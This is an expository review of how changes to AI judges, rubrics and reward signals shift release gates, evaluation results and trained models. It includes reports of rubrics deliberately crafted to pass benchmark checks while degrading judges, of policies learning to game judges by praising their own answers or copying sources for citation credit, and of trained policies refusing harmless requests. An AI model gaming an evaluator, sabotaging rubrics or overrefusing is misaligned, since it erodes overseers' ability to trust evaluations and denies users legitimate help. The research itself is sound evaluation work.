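Models have improved much faster at another part of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well they design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The best of 20 models, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as the best human experts to reach the same score. On this measure, the leading models had doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. But designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals, and a model that runs experiments finds out immediately whether an idea worked. A model's success as a researcher is therefore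 weak evidence that it will be a good judge.

The human ratings used to check a new judge can also change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate a research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be chance. Individual ratings varied so much that only a change of more than about 4.4 points was clear evidence that a person had changed their mind. The importance people gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, so there was no clear evidence of an order change.

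Zhang and colleagues also adjusted an AI judge to match the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The new choices scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the unchanged idea's rating rose by more than that. The researchers concluded that the improvement did not last, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. After correction for the rise in the unchanged idea's rating, the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 0.77 points to a gain of 0.45. The study does show why a single round of human ratings is a poor standard for judging small improvements in an AI judge.

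### What a small shift does to a release gate

Suppose a company releases a new model only if its judge scores the model at least 0.5 standard deviations above the average for past candidates. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 31% of candidates pass. The company then switches to a judge that is 0.31 standard deviations more lenient, the shift that Zhang and Yang measured for Qwen on their anchor set, but keeps the same cutoff score. That cutoff is now 0.19 standard deviations above the new average, so about 42% of candidates pass even if their quality hasn't changed. More than a quarter of the models that pass would have failed under the old judge.

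The same shift matters more for a gate meant to stop only the worst models. With a bar two standard deviations below the average, the old judge would block 2.3% of candidates and the new one only 1.0%, so more than half the models the gate used to stop would now ship.

These figures may understate the effect on a release gate, which often uses a model's average score over many outputs. Zhang and Yang measured the shift against the spread of scores for individual proposals, and averages usually vary less. If the candidates' averages were half as spread out as individual scores, the same shift would be twice as large relative to the spread, and the pass rate in the first example would be 55% instead of 31%.

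If the new judge produces a pure origin change, the company can raise the bar by the size of the shift to restore the old pass rate and approve the same models as before. With an order change, the pass rate can be misleading. Gemma's average shift of 0.11 standard deviations would lower the pass rate only from 31% to 27%, yet at least 39% of the proposals in its top 30% changed. With a collapse like Mistral's, nearly every model ships if the judge's usual score is above the bar, and almost none do if it is below.

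## What happens when the rubric or the judge's prompt is edited?

Teams edit rubrics often, because grading real outputs reveals errors and gaps in them. An edit can improve a judge, but it can also change verdicts the team wanted to keep, and an accuracy test on familiar material may not reveal those changes.

### Why people keep editing rubrics

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals build automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from 100 tweets. The checks were either short programs or prompts for a judge. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

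Five of the nine participants revised their criteria as they graded, adding new ones when they met a new kind of bad output and reinterpreting old ones to fit what the model did. For example, two participants began with a rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most were. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Although grading requires criteria, people also need to grade outputs to work out what their criteria should be.

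Grading also exposed ambiguities. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked only for the symbol, so it matched only the second person's grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model produces new outputs. Their study can't confirm this, since each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool. There is also some evidence against it. The Duke University researchers who rated an idea twice did not significantly change the importance they gave to broad criteria such as originality. People's broad priorities may be more stable than the specific rules in a rubric.

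Later work has treated revision as routine maintenance. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a system that monitors a judge, determines when its prompt needs revising, and uses accumulated feedback to propose new wording. The paper uses "judge drift" more broadly, to mean any loss of agreement between a judge and the people it stands in for, even if only the incoming cases have changed.

### Small edits to wording

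A team that tells a judge to be stricter expects lower scores, and Li used such an edit to test a drift detector. Edits that seem to change nothing are easier to overlook. In Yuchen Zhu's workshop paper, *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the same eight outputs scored 0, 8 and 10 under three versions of a judge's prompt. Zhu uses "prompt-level drift" to mean edits that change a prompt's wording, order or emphasis but not its task.

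Zhu reworded the prompt for the models being judged, which originally told them to answer in three sections. When the new wording only implied this requirement, judges found the format broken in 34 of 48 gradings, up from 8, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75 out of 10. With some other rewordings, the models followed the format better than with the original prompt, so the effect of an edit was hard to predict.

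Editing the judge's prompt changed its verdicts on the same outputs. Of the eight outputs that every version judged, the first version marked the format as broken in all eight, and the later versions marked it as broken in none. If the first version also produced the totals above, as seems likely, 8 of the 34 format failures are outputs that the later versions accepted. Using the third version for those eight would cut the failures to 26 and raise the average from 2.75 to about 4.4.

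The same edit can affect judges differently. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that monitors search and recommendation results. In that system, changing the prompt or reply format shifted the performance of a judge built on OpenAI's o3 by about 0.04, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges built on GPT-5 and Gemini became materially worse under the same guidance.

An edit may also have too little effect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading medical conversations and left the replies unchanged. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since a reply that doesn't mention a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor".

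That explanation doesn't cover a second test, in which the researchers kept the criterion the same and gave the judge one reply written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge found that the first reply met the criterion and the second didn't in only 37.7% of 493 cases. Another small model wrote the replies, and some were probably faulty. Stronger judges may follow edits more closely, but a team can't assume that a judge applies a new rule just because it's in the prompt.

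### Edits that pass the benchmark

A team that revises a rubric can check it on a benchmark, a set of answer pairs for which people have already recorded their preferences. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric that passes this check also works on other material. They ran four main experiments, two on helpfulness and two on harmlessness. Each used 1,000 test pairs from a benchmark and 1,000 from a target domain, which is different material on which a team would later use the judge.

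The table shows how often the main judge, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human preferences in each target domain.

| Target domain | Original rubric | Rubric revised on the benchmark only | Rubric chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: real-world questions | 61.9% | 60.4% | 52.4% |
| Helpfulness: creative writing | 59.1% | 58.2% | 54.5% |
| Harmlessness: RMB dataset | 82.6% | 85.0% | 54.7% |
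| Harmlessness: SafeRLHF dataset | 69.8% | 65.1% | 62.7% |

The benchmark-only revision is the closest to ordinary practice. It raised accuracy on the benchmark in all four experiments, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. In the target domains, accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.9 and 4.7 points in three experiments and rose by 2.4 in the other. With 1,000 pairs, changes of a point or two could be chance, but the fall of 4.7 probably isn't. When Ding and colleagues gave the same rubrics to two other judges, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 8.1. Across all three judges, the average loss was about half a point. An ordinary revision therefore seems as likely to raise accuracy slightly on new material as to lower it slightly, with an occasional larger change that the benchmark doesn't predict.

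For the last column, Ding and colleagues deliberately looked for rubrics that would pass the benchmark check but do damage elsewhere. The largest losses were 9.5 points on helpfulness and 27.9 points on harmlessness, which left the judge only slightly better than guessing. Benchmark accuracy rose a little in both cases. These losses show how much damage the check can miss, but ordinary edits are unlikely to do as much.

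In blind comparisons, both people and language models tended to prefer the harmful rubrics to the originals, so reading the rubrics would not have helped much to detect the harm. Switching to another judge model would not have solved the problem either, because DeepSeek-V3's accuracy also fell, from 73.1% to 54.3%, with the rubric that caused the 27.9-point loss.

Three other ways of rewriting the rubric also lowered the main judge's accuracy in every target domain, in one case by 23.9 points. These results are not a neutral test of ordinary revision because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers picked each method's final rubric partly because it did badly on a sample from the target domain. Two of the three methods also used target examples during the rewriting.

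The appendix is less clear about the benchmark-only revision. Its search used no target data, but according to one passage, the final choice of rubric used target data for every method. If that includes benchmark-only revision, the table's results overstate the risk of ordinary revision.

### One phrase about brevity

A benchmark tests only the trade-offs in its answer pairs. Suppose the online shop's rubric gives equal weight to accuracy and completeness, and a manager adds "and gets straight to the point". Brevity now counts as much as accuracy or completeness. The shop tests the new rubric on two replies about delivery times and then uses it on the headphones question.

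| Reply | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery: correct and concise | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Delivery: rambling, with an error | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Headphones: "Yes, within 30 days." | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Headphones: also explains the label and order number | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The better reply to the delivery question is also the shorter one, so the new phrase only widens its lead. On the headphones question, the more complete reply is longer, and the verdict reverses. The judge now picks the reply that doesn't tell the customer she needs an order number. A benchmark made up of pairs like the first would not detect this reversal, however many pairs it contained.

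Ding and colleagues describe a real reversal of this kind. A user asked what a startup founder at a party might say about helping businesses promote themselves online. With the original rubric, the judge matched the human label by preferring a reply that offered several phrasings. A revised rubric included the instruction "Favor responses that get straight to the point", and the judge switched to a reply with only one phrasing, citing its concision. The revision changed other wording too, so this instruction may not have been the only cause.

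### Effects on trained models

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a harmful rubric affects models that learn from the judge's labels. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 answer pairs from each domain twice, once with the original rubric and once with a harmful one. The researchers then trained one policy on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two policies' answers to new prompts.

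In the target domain, the policy that learned from the harmful rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness. If the rubric had made no difference, the policy would have won about half.

The judge labeled benchmark pairs as accurately with the harmful rubrics as with the originals. Yet policies trained only on its benchmark labels won 43.1% of comparisons on helpfulness and 33.7% on harmlessness, even on benchmark prompts.

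A likely explanation is that accuracy measures how many errors a judge makes but not their direction. Scattered errors partly cancel out in training, but the same number of errors in favour of short answers trains the policy to be brief. In the published examples, one policy gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better, and another refused harmless requests.

DeepSeek-V3 had also written the rubrics, which might have biased its comparisons, but separate reward models gave similar results in the target domains. More importantly, the researchers did not train a policy on labels from the benchmark-only revision, so their results don't show how much an ordinary edit would affect training.

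### What three safeguards recovered

Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards against the harmful rubrics. They gave the judge two or four correctly labelled examples, took a majority vote of three judge models, or required the rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of accuracy the judge still lost in the target domain.

| Target domain | No safeguard | Labelled examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
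|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB dataset | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| SafeRLHF dataset | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The examples made little difference. The three-judge panel's majority vote recovered only 0.1 to 3.7 points, probably because all three judges used the same rubric and so shared many of its errors. Even this gain may be overstated, because the researchers compared the panel with a single judge using the original rubric, and a panel might have been more accurate than that judge anyway.

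The second benchmark helped most in three of the four experiments, but it did not help in the worst case. The rubric that caused the 27.9-point loss raised accuracy on the second benchmark from 86.9% to 89.2%.

None of these safeguards used labelled examples from the target domain. Even 100 labelled pairs would have exposed a fall from 83% to 55%, though reliably detecting a loss of one or two points would take thousands. Whoever approves an edit therefore needs evidence of how the judge performs on the material it will evaluate, as well as a benchmark score.

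### Rubrics that change during training

Leaving a rubric unedited also has drawbacks, because the judge keeps making known mistakes, such as the false alarms that MagicSchool reduced by softening its rubrics.

In reinforcement learning, a fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the policy changes, because the policy can learn tricks that the rubric's writers did not foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that learned to praise their own answers. A sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant" often convinced the judge that the advice was relevant.

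Criteria can also stop distinguishing between answers. A common training method compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. Once every answer earns full marks on a criterion, that criterion no longer affects which answers the method reinforces.

Several research groups have therefore used a language model to update the rubric during training. Rezaei and colleagues had a model compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier one. The model then wrote about eight criteria for each prompt, covering differences that the human-written rubric had missed.

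*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. The system also added penalties for tricks, such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations, and discarded new criteria that gave every report the same score.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) made more limited changes while training a model to write video scripts. Their system replaced a criterion only when all eight scripts for a prompt had earned full marks on it. In one case, every script included all the elements the user had asked for, so the system replaced that criterion with one on whether the ending explained the earlier clues. The scripts' scores then ranged from zero to full marks.

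The updates helped in all three studies, though by different amounts. Rezaei and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The policy's win rate was 46.4% with the fixed human-written rubric and 55.0% with updates. After a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. In the study by Shao and colleagues, removing the updates lowered scores by up to 2 points on average across three tests, and the gap widened as training went on.

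Tian and colleagues' best version scored 75.8 out of 100, 3.8 points higher than with fixed rubrics. Its new criteria penalised flaws in the current scripts. Criteria that rewarded good qualities gained only 2.0 points. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts from the best version and the fixed-rubric version. The majority preferred the best version's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13.

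Updating a rubric is not always better than leaving it alone. Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods for updating rubrics to video scripts, including the one from Shao and colleagues. The two methods scored 1.2 and 1.6 points below the matching fixed rubrics. Tian and colleagues argue that such methods can remove criteria that still separate good scripts from bad ones. The comparison may be unfair to the earlier methods, which were designed for different tasks.

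Changing a rubric in the middle of training causes less trouble than changing one at a release gate, where the pass mark may have been set under the old rubric. The training method compares only answers to the same prompt, and the judge can grade them all with the same rubric. Tian and colleagues' system regrades all eight scripts on any new criteria before the policy learns from them. But the average reward becomes hard to interpret over time, because it can fall when the criteria become harder. All three groups measured progress with separate tests whose criteria stayed fixed.

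*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists three risks of rubrics that update themselves: feedback loops between the rubric and the policy, drifting criteria, and dependence on the evaluating model. Shao and colleagues partly tested the third. They replaced the OpenAI models that graded reports and wrote criteria with Qwen3-8B, the much weaker model their policy started from. The gain from 1,000 steps of training was still 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the OpenAI models.

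The risk is greater in the study of video scripts, because GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts. If GPT-5.4 favors unusual features, the policy could have learned to produce them without writing better scripts. The students' preferences and similar verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5 make it unlikely that this explains the whole gain.

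## Do judges favour answers from their own model family?

Many judges favour answers from their own model or from others in its family, meaning related models from the same developer, such as Anthropic's Claude models or Alibaba's Qwen models. The effect varies widely, and a few judges disfavour them. A team that changes its judge may therefore also change which systems get an unearned advantage.

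### Biased, or simply better?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve. A judge that usually picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better.

Suppose the online shop's chatbot and judge use the same underlying model. The shop compares its chatbot with a rival on 100 questions, and staff prefer the shop's chatbot on 60 and the rival on 40. The table shows what a fair judge and a biased one might do.

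| | Fair judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the shop's chatbot overall | 58 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Picks the shop's chatbot when staff prefer the rival | 4 of 40 (10%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Picks the rival when staff prefer the shop's chatbot | 6 of 60 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Difference between the two error rates | 0 points | 30 points |

The fair judge picks its own model's replies more often than not, but it errs against its own model as often as in its favour. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the term "error bias" for the difference in the last row. Measuring it requires a trusted label for each comparison, usually from a person or, for tasks such as mathematics, from a known correct answer.

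*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of stronger models' preference for their own answers was legitimate, because those answers were objectively better. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they were more likely than weaker models to favour their own answer over a correct one.

Even this harmful part may not be self-preference, because a model that gets a question wrong may also judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the other model's wrong answers as often as its own, its errors do not depend on who wrote the answer.

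Repeating four earlier studies with this control showed that it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 points of that remained after the control. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19 points remained. The Qwen figure comes from only 50 questions, and all the judges tested are now old. Still, the result means that many published figures for self-preference are probably too high.

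### Recognition or familiarity?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. In their fine-tuning experiments, self-preference increased with a model's ability to identify its own writing. They also told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 which model had written each of two news summaries. On one dataset, swapping these labels reversed the judges' preference.

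*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) offered a simpler explanation based on perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. Judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. A judge's own writing usually has low perplexity for that judge, so this tendency would favour its own answers even if it did not recognise them.

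Later evidence mostly supports familiarity as the explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges gave each token in text from their own family about twice the probability they gave tokens in text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the statistical link between family and verdict by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, since another shared trait could make text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to the judge.

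Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't stop judges from favouring their own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's answers to doctors' questions, with and without the models' names. Self-preference was slightly stronger when the names were hidden.

### How common is it?

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Jinming Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers out of 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose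 a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of comparisons, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, at 23 points below its baseline. Seven models were poor at telling good answers from clearly worse ones, so their results mean little. Of the other 13, six favoured their own answers, four favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

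Self-preference can also differ between versions of the same model. It was only 2 points in an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 but 23 points in version 3.2. These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers were equally good. In a check on deliberately close cases, the two models' judgments of whether answers were equally good matched those of human experts 80% of the time.

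The study by Ansari and colleagues covered newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. On 620 questions, each model ranked all eight answers from best to worst. All eight judges, including Claude Sonnet 5, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges ranked those same answers. The average difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the study compared judges with each other rather than with a trusted label, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

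The same study shows that a judge can appear to favour its own answers when it ranks them but not when it scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of competing answers. A strict judge can give its own answers low scores and competing answers even lower ones, so its scores alone may hide self-preference.

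Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favoured answers from their own model family, using four families of older open-weight models. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families. Yi's answers received 49.7% of the available support from Yi judges and 42.1% from judges in the other three families. Yi judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points, even though they gave its answers only about half of the support. The gain from having a related judge ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and accounting for human verdicts did not reduce the overall effect.

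Judges can favour their own model's answers even when the criteria are precise. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs passed specific tests, which software could check exactly. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Its failures may have been harder to spot, but when programs were grouped by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest. The largest Qwen judge showed no clear self-preference on this task.

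Several other studies found that changing the judge's model family made little difference to their results. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) replaced a GPT judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the five systems it tested kept the same order. In *User as Code* (2026), a Gemini judge and a Claude judge ranked seven systems identically on two memory tests. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent family advantage with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judges, though each scored its own model slightly higher on one of two measures.

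These results don't contradict the others, because a bias smaller than the gaps between systems doesn't change their ranking. Some of the judging was also narrow. One task in the PULSE study was to decide whether a predicted change to a document matched a known correct one, which leaves little room for a preference in style. Self-preference is a greater risk when systems are close in quality and the criteria are open to interpretation.

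### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model was trained on the judge's outputs. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. This matters in practice because many developers train models on text generated by stronger ones.

In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three original models then judged pairs of these "students" on two tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

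The preference leakage score compares two judges that have each taught a student model. For each student, it measures how far the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a share of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The final score is the average of this result and the one for Gemini's student.

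With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. A score of 23.6% would result if each judge gave its own student a 62% win rate and the other judge gave that student 38%.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test for GPT-4o and Gemini with judges less closely related to the models that wrote the training data.

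| Relationship between judge and source of training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source was itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Close relative (such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Distant relative (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The fall may overstate how much relatedness between models matters, because the more distantly related models were also weaker judges, and less consistent verdicts would make any preference harder to detect. The training method also affected the score, which was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers and the students learned from those choices by direct preference optimisation.

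The judges identified their own students' answers with between 30% and 53% accuracy, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which student had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the students had picked up distinctive habits. Rewriting answers to remove their style reduced the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but did not reduce the score for GPT and Llama, which was already low.

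The leakage score doesn't use trusted labels, so it shows that judges disagree in a predictable direction but not which judge is right. A separate test with human labels shows that errors are part of the explanation. GPT-4 had an error bias of 17.8 points in favour of models trained on its outputs when it compared their answers with those of other models.

### Upgrading the judge and the chatbot together

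A shop that builds both its chatbot and its judge on one company's models may upgrade them at the same time. Suppose the old and new chatbots both deserve a score of 3.5, and a judge adds 0.3 points to replies from its own model version and 0.1 to replies from another version in its family.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| New judge | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Judge from another family | 3.5 | 3.5 |

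The shop's reported score stays at 3.8 after the joint upgrade because the new judge adds the same 0.3 points to its own version's replies as the old judge did. With no change in quality, the score will rise to 4.0 if the new judge adds 0.5 points instead, or fall to 3.5 if the shop moves to a judge from another family.

Grading both chatbots with the same judge, the usual way to make a comparison fair, doesn't solve this problem. The old judge would rate the new chatbot as worse than the old one, and the new judge would rate it as better. This disagreement may be a sign of self-preference, although the new judge might also have detected a real improvement that the old judge missed.

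Researchers have measured several parts of this example, though with different models and scales. The comparison of DeepSeek versions shows that self-preference can grow between releases. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges overrated models from their own families, including older ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour models from their own families.

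*Feedback Forensics* (2025) directly measured the effect of changing the judge's model family, though on scores for personality traits rather than quality. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge lowered the average trait scores of Gemini models by 0.025 and raised those of Claude models by 0.016, relative to GPT models. Both shifts are consistent with judges favouring their own family, but they were small on average and concentrated in certain traits.

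The combined effect is an inference, because none of these studies upgraded a judge and a policy together and compared the change in score with human ratings. The size of any false gain is unknown and could be close to zero for families whose judges show little self-preference.

### When a related judge may be useful

A blanket ban on related judges could make training worse. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that a high score on the benchmark was necessary for good results in reinforcement learning but not sufficient, because results also depended on the training set-up. It advises teams to follow a leading reward model's recipe in their own workflow instead of using the finished model. A team that does this may well build its reward model from the same starting model as its policy.

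A reward model related to the policy might be better at distinguishing between the policy's answers, because it already represents that kind of text well. Self-preference may also do less harm in training than at a release gate. When training compares answers from the same policy, a bonus given equally to all of them has no effect. But the bonus is unlikely to be exactly equal, and if the judge favours the answers most typical of its family, training could make the policy's style more pronounced. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to help policies exploit flaws in their judges, but they did not test this.

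A team could therefore train with a reward model related to the policy and use a judge from another family to decide whether the result is good enough to release. That judge needs to be unrelated to both the policy and the models that supplied the training data.

### Which remedies work?

Switching to a judge from another family removes the preference for the team's own model, but can introduce a preference for a competitor's. If the team replaces a GPT judge with a Claude judge, any rival chatbot built on Claude may score higher. The best judge is unrelated to every system being compared, but one may be hard to find when the comparison includes all the leading families.

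A second judge from another family can also catch other kinds of error. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested judges with misleading cues, such as a false claim of expert support. When a second model checked a Qwen judge's work, a larger or newer Qwen model helped less than GPT-4o on three of four kinds of cue.

Using a panel of judges from different model families reduces self-preference. If one judge in a panel of five adds 0.3 points to the scores of models from its own family, the panel's average for those models rises by only 0.06. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate judges mattered more than variety. But Awuni and colleagues found that weighting a panel towards one candidate's family changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

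Changes to the prompt have given mixed results. Jinming Yang and colleagues had four self-preferring judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 70% in one judge, LongCat, and by much less in the others. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that asking judges to reason before answering reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it increased self-preference in some models.

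Removing style is also unreliable. It roughly halved the leakage score for GPT and Gemini, but when Li and colleagues tried paraphrasing in their test with human labels, the error bias rose slightly, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Rewriting can also remove qualities that customers value, such as a clear layout.

The most effective method in that test was to measure the judge's bias on a separate set of examples and adjust its verdicts to correct for it, which reduced the error bias to 7.3 points. Human labels make such a correction possible, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the bias. In the shop's example, 100 labelled comparisons put the biased judge's 30-point error bias between about 13 and 47 points. Detecting a 7-point bias would take about 400 labelled comparisons. The shop would also need new labels after an upgrade, because staff would not yet have compared the new chatbot's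 replies with the rival's.

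## How does a change in the reward signal reach the trained model?

In much current training, the model learns from the differences between the scores of several answers to the same prompt. A new judge that scores every answer half a point higher may therefore have no effect on training, even if it changes which models pass a release gate. A judge that ranks the answers differently, or a new signal added to the reward, can greatly change the model's behaviour.

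### Answers compete only within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used training method in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer gets an advantage, a number for how well it did compared with the rest of its group. Lambert describes the calculation:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

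Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An advantage of zero has no effect.

Suppose the online shop's chatbot writes four replies, A to D, to the headphones question, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 and the sample standard deviation is 0.82. Reply A has an advantage of (2 − 3) / 0.82 = −1.22, replies B and C have 0, and reply D has 1.22. The table shows what happens to these advantages if the judge changes.

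| Judge | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3, 3, 4 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| Adds 0.5 to every score | 2.5, 3.5, 3.5, 4.5 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| Doubles the gaps between scores | 1, 3, 3, 5 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| Swaps the scores of A and D | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 1.22, 0, 0, −1.22 |
| Gives every reply a 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Adding half a point to every score makes no difference in training because the mean rises by the same amount, nor does doubling the gaps between scores, because the standard deviation doubles too. At a release gate, however, the extra half point would raise the average of these four replies from 3.0 to the shop's pass mark of 3.5.

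Swapping the scores of A and D teaches the policy to write the kind of reply that the old judge scored lowest. A change in order always has some effect of this kind if the answers that trade places belong to the same group. Answers to different prompts are never compared with each other. If a new judge is stricter about returns and more lenient about deliveries, its ranking of all the shop's replies will change, but the ranking within each group may not. The Gemma upgrade that Zhang and Yang tested reordered research proposals on different topics, so their results don't show how much it would reorder several answers to one prompt.

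When every reply gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. When the scores are almost the same, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them. If the judge gives 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, the last reply has an advantage of 1.5, which is larger than reply D's advantage even though D had a clear lead. A judge that has lost most of its resolution could turn random differences into strong training signals.

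### When a uniform shift does affect training

A shift cancels out only if it applies equally to every reward in the group, and the top of the scale can prevent this. If a new judge is two points more lenient but can't score above 5, the four replies get 4, 5, 5 and 5. Their advantages are −1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so training no longer favours the best reply over the two middling ones.

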